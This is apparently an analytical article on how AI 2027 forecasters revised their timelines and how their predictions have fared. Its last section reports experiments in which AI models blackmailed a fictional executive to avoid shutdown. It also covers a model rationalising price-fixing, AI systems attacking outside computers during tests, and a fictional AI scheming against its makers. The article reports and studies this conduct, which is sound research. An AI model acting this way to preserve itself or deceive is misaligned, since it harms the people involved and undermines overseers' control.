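The model's first stage, which covers the automation of coding, extends METR's trend until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which it can replace a project's entire coding staff. Computing power and the number of researchers may grow more slowly in future, which would slow the trend, while help from AI speeds it up.

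An Automated Coder lets a company run experiments faster, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from them. The project calls this skill research taste. In the model, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, when AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends largely on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

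After that, AI improves itself. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's usefulness to research takes less time than the last, even with no new computing power. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations the doublings do get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the April model. It is therefore uncertain whether there would be an explosion at all, as well as how fast it would be.

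With Lifland's central parameters, the April model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The new model put it in December 2031. The five-year difference came from several changes:

- Lifland's new parameter estimates added about a year.
- A smaller effect from AI's help with research added about two years.
- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year.
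- Counting the computing power needed for experiments added about a year.

The April model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast. The AI Futures Project had not noticed this assumption, which ignores that later improvements are harder to find. A bug also made AI helpful too early in the model. The project acknowledges that fixing these errors changed its dates more than the new evidence since April did.

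Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the new model's forecast. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly in case the model had more undiscovered mistakes. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, even though his intuition favoured earlier dates. When he replaced the superexponential assumption with a plain exponential, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, but using a recent four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

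METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superexponential growth and doesn't separate research taste from coding. Its date is not far from those of the more complicated model, which is mildly reassuring. But it wasn't designed to predict takeoff, so it can't be used to check the more complicated model's takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the more complicated model less on takeoff than on timelines, and didn't trust it very much on timelines either.

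### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had found two alternatives to time horizons. It was never clear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of one month would do or whether it would have to be 100 years.

Coding uplift avoids much of this problem. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the project tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive in spring 2028.

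Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift was very uncertain, but the forecast date depends on it less than one might expect. The date would be autumn 2027 if AI made programmers four times as fast, as Anthropic's employees reported in April, and early 2029 if it made them 1.3 times as fast. The doubling time matters at least as much. Taken at face value, the employees' reports imply a doubling time of only about two months. Kokotajlo settled on five months after correcting for an unusually strong model and considering other researchers' opinions.

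The revenue method assumes that a leading company's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it relies on a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. The authors said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but might still have been biased towards their existing views. The three methods also describe the same few companies during the same boom, so if the boom slowed, all three would probably be wrong.

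### The authors' dates

Press reports about these forecasts often compared different milestones and confused modes with medians. An Automated Coder is a less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, because it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. AGI is what the authors now call TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI). The dates are the authors' own medians, after any adjustments to the models, except where the table gives a probability.

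| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about 1.5 years earlier than before | about 1.5 years earlier than before |
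| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) |

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 his two models gave, because he allowed for the possibility that the models were wrong. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028. Several newspapers attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the AI Futures Project points out that the site labeled them as based on Lifland's parameters. The project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default to reduce confusion. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the team wrote to the newspapers, and the only one that answered denied making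 any mistake.

The forecasts since August 2026 also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or deliberate slowdown. Before then, the forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for such delays. A pause in 2027 would therefore make the November dates wrong about what actually happens, but it would not refute the forecast.

### The November 2026 shift

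In early November METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the rise in the combined benchmark score sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29. Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Good forecasters are sometimes surprised by outcomes they thought that unlikely, but this forecast was of the model's central quantity and looked less than three months into the future. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate, which had a wide range, was too high.

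The team mostly concluded that the model was wrong. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these was February 2027. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already matched an average human researcher's taste in September. The median date moved later when the team also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because this implied slower growth than most of the remaining simulations showed.

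This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the rarest simulations, which the team had thought about least. The team also made several simpler projections:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much uplift each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
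| Extending employees' reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |

These projected dates all fall within about a year of each other, but most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. If Anthropic's figures are unusual, or its staff overestimate their own speed, several of the projections will be wrong for the same reason.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments may have grown faster than usual. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause of faster progress, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

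He also doubts how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In an earlier post he had assumed a factor of seven, but he now calculates that a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. His calculation treats working seven times as fast as equivalent to having 7² = 49 times as many people, since large teams are less efficient. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

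That comparison probably understates AI's effect, because OpenAI asked about giving up the newest models for GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3. But asking people what they would trade may well be more reliable than asking how many times faster they feel, so the comparison is a serious reason to doubt the largest estimates.

Another objection, made in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is that extrapolated horizons are much longer than data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google suggest. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 forecast are more than 100 times as long. Some difference is unsurprising, because real research is messier than METR's tasks. If the ratio were constant, it would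 only delay the forecast dates. A factor of 33, for example, would delay them by the time horizons take to double about five times. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons are increasing faster on the benchmark than in real research.

A reader can accept the forecast for AI research and still reject the forecast for AGI, which assumes that automated researchers will soon produce AI that surpasses experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no bearing on this assumption, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect quickly. Medicine and diplomacy, for instance, lack the automatic tests that programming has. This objection affects the scenario's later events, in which AI advises officials and generals, much more than its events inside the laboratory.

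Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This forecast seems to reflect the evidence better than confidently predicting 2027 or dismissing it. METR's estimate deserves weight because METR saw internal data, but it is a single, uncertain estimate about one company.

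### What the revisions show

Forecasters who learn something new every few months should revise their forecast that often, and those who never revise are probably ignoring evidence. The direction of the revisions is more informative than their frequency. If forecasters can tell that their next revision will make the date earlier, they should make that change now, so the direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict.

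By that standard, Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to have updated too slowly before 2025. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Since then their dates have moved later, then earlier, which looks more like a response to mixed evidence. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November changes came from people still catching up with what AI companies had been saying for months, while Tadepalli thinks people changed their forecasts too quickly.

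The April 2026 revision rested partly on new evidence and partly on personal judgement. METR's new measurements and several strong new models persuaded the AI Futures Project's forecasters that horizons were doubling faster, so they moved their dates earlier. In the same update, the project reports, Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months. His judgement may have been sensible, but no measurement had shown that the requirement was lower.

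The December revision is the clearest sign of a weak model. It shifted the dates by three to five years, and a good part of that came from correcting a hidden assumption and a bug. Anyone using the April model had therefore been relying on an error larger than most of the disagreements about its inputs. A simulation's spread of dates covers uncertainty about the parameters, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong. Lifland tried to allow for this by moving his dates later, which looked wise in 2025 but less so by November 2026, when the surprise favoured earlier dates.

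The November forecast is now fairly close to the year the flawed April model gave as most likely. If AI automates research in 2027, that would support the authors' judgement that this was a serious possibility, but not the April model's equations. They replaced those equations because they exaggerated how much early AI would help with research.

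## Grading scenarios against later events

Readers can check a scenario against later events without looking at its models. Daniel Kokotajlo has the longest record to check. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and it describes each year from 2022 to 2026.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

For *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), a reader outside Kokotajlo's team listed 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 from *What 2026 Looks Like*. Each one scored 2 if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

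| Year | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully right. The share fell from seven out of nine in the first year to seven out of sixteen in the third, as one would expect when each year's forecast builds on a guess about the year before. The evaluation lists the last two totals as 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

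The evaluation also rates each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Correctness averages 1.43, and correctness multiplied by difficulty averages 3.37. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4, which is between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend" on the evaluation's scale. Every clear miss had a difficulty of at least 3. The essay therefore did best on easier predictions, though a grader who already knows the outcome may underrate how hard it was to foresee.

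Some of the successes are still impressive. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, goes through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. For 2025, he expected developers to care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. He also predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right.

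His largest miss was expecting AI to flood politics with persuasive material and censorship until liberals and conservatives used separate versions of the internet. He also expected many new chip factories by 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, maths and web research problems.

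The technical predictions seemed to do better than the social ones, according to the evaluation. The propaganda miss fits this pattern, because it was mainly a mistake about how governments, parties and companies would choose to use a technology that more or less worked. But Kokotajlo didn't always exaggerate AI's effect on society. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and by his account there were already billions. He also isn't sure how badly he did on propaganda, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

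None of these gradings is very rigorous. The evaluation's writer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Lifland did not review every item or endorse every score. Scott Alexander, another of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gave the much-repeated verdict "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten, but immediately qualified it with a list of misses.

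Graders can also disagree completely about a single item. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of 2023. The evaluation counts this among his best predictions, but Collier counts it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models. The evaluation ranks his prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 among his worst, while a commenter thought it was exactly right. With only 35 items, a few disagreements like these would change the totals noticeably.

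### Remembering only the success

People still discuss the 2021 essay because it did well, which makes it weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. Suppose that 20 people write detailed scenarios, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking impressive five years later through luck alone. The chance that at least one looks impressive is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If readers forget the other 19, they will mistake luck for skill.

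The remedy is to grade rival forecasts as well. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. That record is more ordinary than Kokotajlo's, but *Situational Awareness* was also famous, so it can't represent the forgotten forecasts either. A fair sample would have to include obscure scenarios that someone chose before knowing how they turned out.

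Many people began watching AI 2027 in April 2025, before it had a track record, so its results suffer much less from this kind of selection. Kokotajlo's earlier success is still some reason to listen to him. When Collier asked how much that success should change her mind about AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

### The pace of progress

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimates how fast real events moved compared with the scenario. For each numerical prediction, it calculates a pace of progress by dividing the actual speed of development by the speed AI 2027 predicted. A pace of 1 means development is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

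One of the predictions concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real problems in open-source software. The best score when AI 2027 came out was 72%, and the scenario had it reaching 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Progress was therefore

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19,

or about a fifth of the predicted gain. Even at the end of the year the best score was only 81%. Other forecasters had been too optimistic about this benchmark as well. Some of the shortfall may be the benchmark's fault, since OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recounts.

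| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% coding time horizon | A typical simulation with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly longer horizons | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
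| AI's speed-up of software research | Higher from the start | About where the scenario began | Far behind |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted, perhaps without a larger training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon figure would have been 0.66 if Lifland and Kokotajlo had used the mistaken line in their published graph. Their assessment of computing power is also uncertain, because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

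Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff runs from about the beginning to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

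This calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's path and that only the speed is uncertain, so any pace above zero eventually leads to superintelligence. Even at a pace of 0.17, the scenario's takeoff would end in 2041. If AI research hit an obstacle the scenario left out, the only sign in the calculation would be a lower and lower pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they rely on judgement to do so.

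### Averages that disagree

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If those seven had all been exactly on pace, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only

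(15 × 0.75 − 7) / 8 ≈ 0.53.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the averages by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. This is a good reason, and the choice made their own forecast look worse, but they made it after seeing the results. Someone who cared mainly about data centres could reasonably have reported 84%.

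Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, said the most important part of the forecast was its measure of how much AI speeds up research, and pointed out that this had the lowest score, 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that most of the shortfall arose because they had since lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in April 2025, the starting point.

For example, suppose a team believes that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and predicts that this will rise to 1.4 times by the end of the year. It later learns that the starting figure was really 1.05, and at the end of the year it measures 1.25. The speedup has grown by 0.2, as predicted, but measured from the original 1.2 it has grown by only 0.05, or 25% of the predicted pace.

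So 17% doesn't mean that AI's usefulness was growing at a sixth of the predicted speed. The blog's objection still has some merit, though. In the scenario, AI's help with research makes later progress accelerate, so a world that starts with less of that help will take longer to reach the acceleration, even if the help grows as fast as expected.

### The summer regrading

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading, giving a preliminary figure of about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, again depending on the predictions included and the averaging method. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

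AI progress may well have sped up during those months, but the graders also changed which predictions they graded. They removed predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the very poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. They also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. Dropping old items makes sense when the aim is to estimate where AI stands now, but it means the rise from 65% to 75% or more is not a clean measurement of faster progress.

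The worst result in August was for public awareness of AI, where the survey that Lifland and colleagues had chosen in advance showed no increase. They wondered if they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on the forum version replied that their impression came from the kind of people they meet, and that he trusted the survey more. They agreed that, without other evidence, readers should also trust the survey more.

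In the same discussion, one author suggested that they perhaps should have left out public awareness, since whether the public notices AI doesn't affect how fast it improves. That is right if the scenario is only meant to predict when AI will automate research. But AI 2027 also forecasts how voters and officials will respond, and public awareness is one of the few parts of that response that anyone has measured. Leaving it out would make the scenario look more accurate by reducing what it claims.

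The graders found the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and its section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. Leading American companies also hadn't reached the security level that the scenario gave OpenBrain. The graders accepted a loose match for the scenario's prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind. They estimated the actual gap at about seven months in one version of their post and about four in another, and called the prediction basically right in both.

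### Outside checks

People outside the team have used different methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in the autumn of 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario. This result is weaker than it sounds because the scenario was only about five months old at the point being checked. A one-month delay over that period means events moved at roughly 80% of the predicted pace, and events a few months ahead are not very hard to predict.

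A man in Hamburg who has no connection with the authors runs a tracker that follows 53 predictions. AI agents collect the evidence, and he approves each change of status. In 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

He counts 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure rises to 61% if we leave out the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if we also leave out the "emerging" ones. All three figures are correct, and the result depends mostly on whether "emerging" means that a prediction is starting to come true or that it hasn't come true.

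The tracker's founder thinks that risks are arriving before the capabilities that should have produced them. His best example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before Agent-2 has comparable skills in the scenario. But finding security flaws is also a capability, so it is simpler to say that AI was ahead of the scenario in hacking and behind it on the benchmarks its authors happened to choose.

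FutureSearch had expected slower progress than *AI 2027* forecast, but a year later it found the parallels with real events unnerving, as it reported in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It was not entirely an outsider, since it had contributed dates to the original timelines supplement. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts to contract directly with OpenBrain, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario's Agent-1 becomes a good hacker because it learned to program. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and limited access to the model to roughly 40 organisations.

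Some other parallels are much looser. In the scenario's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because it had refused some military uses of its models. (A federal judge blocked the designation.) Both events involve politics and AI safety, but a government blacklisting a company is very different from a company sidelining its own employees. If a match can be this loose, a reader could find one for almost any prediction about governments and AI.

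FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to grade, because it can't measure how many details were right or how close they were. It also treats China's absence from events as a reason to expect China to matter less. After this review, it moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. A one-year shift seems about right, since the resemblances it found were mostly in politics and security and had little to do with the date.

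### The record at the end of 2026

AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. That annualises to $68 billion, so the company passed the predicted figure months before the end of the year. This is one of the scenario's clearest successes because the prediction was numerical, seemed high at the time, and was confirmed by a filing.

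Revenue shows that people are paying for AI, but not which decisions they let it make. Kokotajlo argued in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. It is also hard to fake with a well-chosen benchmark. The blog's writer answered that revenue was enormous for such a young technology but small for one as capable as the benchmarks implied. He took that gap as evidence that businesses have trouble fitting AI into their work. Both points seem partly right.

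In the scenario, OpenBrain also keeps its best model to itself, and the January 2027 entry limits knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group. This looked doubtful in February 2026, when a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading objected that the public seemed to get the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. By then the prediction appeared to be right, even though its date had not arrived. Outsiders still can't measure how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones.

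Forecasts about government access to models are harder to grade. In June 2026 the White House ordered a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

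AI 2027 correctly predicted that the American government would become closely involved with the leading companies. Its authors also thought major intervention was unlikely before someone built an automated research engineer, but in June the government forced a company to withdraw its best models, which looks like major intervention. Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario the companies partly seek the government's involvement, because they want its help with security and don't want officials to discover hidden capabilities later. A grader who asks only whether government involvement increased would mark the prediction as correct and miss that it came earlier than expected and through compulsion.

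### Five months ahead

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues said that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The two statements are compatible because the August figure combined many kinds of prediction, while the November one covers only the acceleration of AI research, the quantity that had scored worst in February.

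The change came from the team's estimate, based on METR's report, that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. AI 2027 has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. Averaging that with 1, as the timelines supplement does, gives about 1.45 for overall progress, so the team's estimate is ahead of the scenario.

AI might still be behind the scenario's schedule, though. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's progress means AI alone multiplies the speed by 1.24 to 2.6. The scenario's figure of 1.45 falls inside that range.

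Using a single company is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the scenario's figures also describe one leading company. Anthropic itself provided some support in a stock market filing, quoted by Cotra, where it said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

The comparison doesn't mean that the whole scenario is running five months early. That would have put a superhuman coder in October 2026, a much stronger claim than the team made. The remaining events may not keep the same lead, because, as Mowshowitz points out, small differences in how quickly an exponential process speeds up can greatly change when things happen. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility.

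### Early chapters and later ones

Most of the formal grading of AI 2027 has been done by the team that wrote it. They published their predictions, reported embarrassing results and, in February, chose the less flattering average. An outsider would still be better placed to decide whether a failed item should stay in the test, or whether four months and seven months both count as "about six". It would help if forecasters named the grader and the rules for averaging before the results came in.

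Lifland and Kokotajlo also point out when a correct prediction means little. AI 2027 describes companies training a model to follow a written specification, and they comment that this was already true when they published, so "this was an easy one". Such items deserve little weight, because almost everyone would have predicted them.

A more serious limitation is that only the part of AI 2027 that predicts ordinary progress has been graded. A reader of Second Thoughts divides the scenario into two stories. In the first, AI keeps improving at roughly the familiar rate until early 2027, and in the second, it quickly takes over most office work. He objects that the first story can come true without the second.

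The first story could have a nearly perfect record and hardly change the odds, if rival forecasts predicted much the same events. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to an explosive takeoff and to slower, more complicated progress, and that events up to 2026 were 60% likely under the explosive view and 50% likely under the slower one. After seeing those events, the reader should raise the chance of the explosive view only from 50% to about 55%.

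The blog's writer thinks the two views make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that it would be hard to interpret without care. He worried that people would fail to change their minds because none of it would be conclusive. The November data support him to some extent. An AI-driven doubling of a company's progress would be much less surprising on the explosive view than on the slower one, so it is better evidence about which view is right than another year of rising revenue.

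Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 covers fewer years than his 2021 essay but more technological change. For the essay, he had to predict the steps from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. AI 2027 adds huge teams of agents, AI that keeps learning as it works, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. Getting the earlier steps right is some evidence of good judgement, but forecasts of the later ones have not yet been tested.

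### How many graded items concern AI decisions

The 15 numerical predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded in February are about things like computing power, benchmark scores, money and how much AI speeds up research, not how AI systems behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo also commented on nine passages of the story, a few of which touch on the choices that AI systems make or that people let them make.

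Three of the nine include claims about disposition:

- OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. The comment is only about whether real models could help with hacking and bioweapons.
- Training gives a model certain drives, and the company hopes that it will be honest. This is the passage that was already true at publication.
- Agent-1 flatters researchers and lies in a few rigged demonstrations, but real use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The comment covers only the last claim. It mentions a possible counterexample, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and can't decide whether it counts, because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

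Two more passages are about delegation. In one, AI assistants ask their users to confirm purchases, but the comment does not mention confirmation. In the other, coding agents work more like employees and make substantial changes on their own, a description Lifland and Kokotajlo judge fairly accurate.

In February the authors assessed one open prediction about what AI systems tend to do and left it undecided. They also assessed one about how much people let AI systems do and marked it as broadly right. The August comments on China, security and computing power added no predictions about AI behaviour. Kokotajlo made bolder predictions about AI behaviour in his 2021 essay. He predicted that AI systems would not deceive people in any clever way in 2024, and that researchers would later set up situations in which an AI could profit from treachery and then argue about the confusing results. Collier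 thinks the argument certainly happened in 2025.

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that the imbalance is hard to avoid, because nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This fits Agent-4, which behaves well as part of its plan, but it is too pessimistic about simple dishonesty, which researchers can often catch by checking a model's answers. In any case, the scenario's most important AI decisions were still in the future when the gradings came out. Agent-3 tells white lies in April 2027, and Agent-4 begins to work against its makers that September.

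## How AI systems act in ethical tests and real incidents

Researchers can already study the disposition of AI systems by putting them in situations where lying, blackmail or force would help them, and watching what they do. They can also examine real incidents, because several AI systems attacked strangers' computers during safety tests in 2026.

A well-made experiment can catch a habit of bending the truth, such as Agent-3's, in an afternoon, but Agent-4 would probably pass it.

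### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 AI models from several developers access to the email of a made-up company. Each model read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of attempts, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In those runs, the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in its instructions. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only one of these. Explicit orders not to do such things made blackmail much rarer but did not eliminate it.

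Critics reasonably called the set-up contrived. The emails included both a secret and a motive, and the scenario ruled out most harmless responses. A language model trained on many thrillers might well continue the plot. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use.

The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the attempts where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is some evidence against the view that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs does not always reflect them.

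Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, have not blackmailed anyone in this test. It was already one of the best-known tests in the field by then, so a perfect score could mean better character or just familiarity with the test. Newer models can still act unethically in other tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

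### Which training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) examines which kinds of training improve a model's conduct in general and which improve only its test score. Older Claude models trained directly on cases like those in the test scored higher on it, but did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

Less direct training worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. In the training conversations, someone else faced the choice, so the model was not just repeating a memorised answer in the test. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

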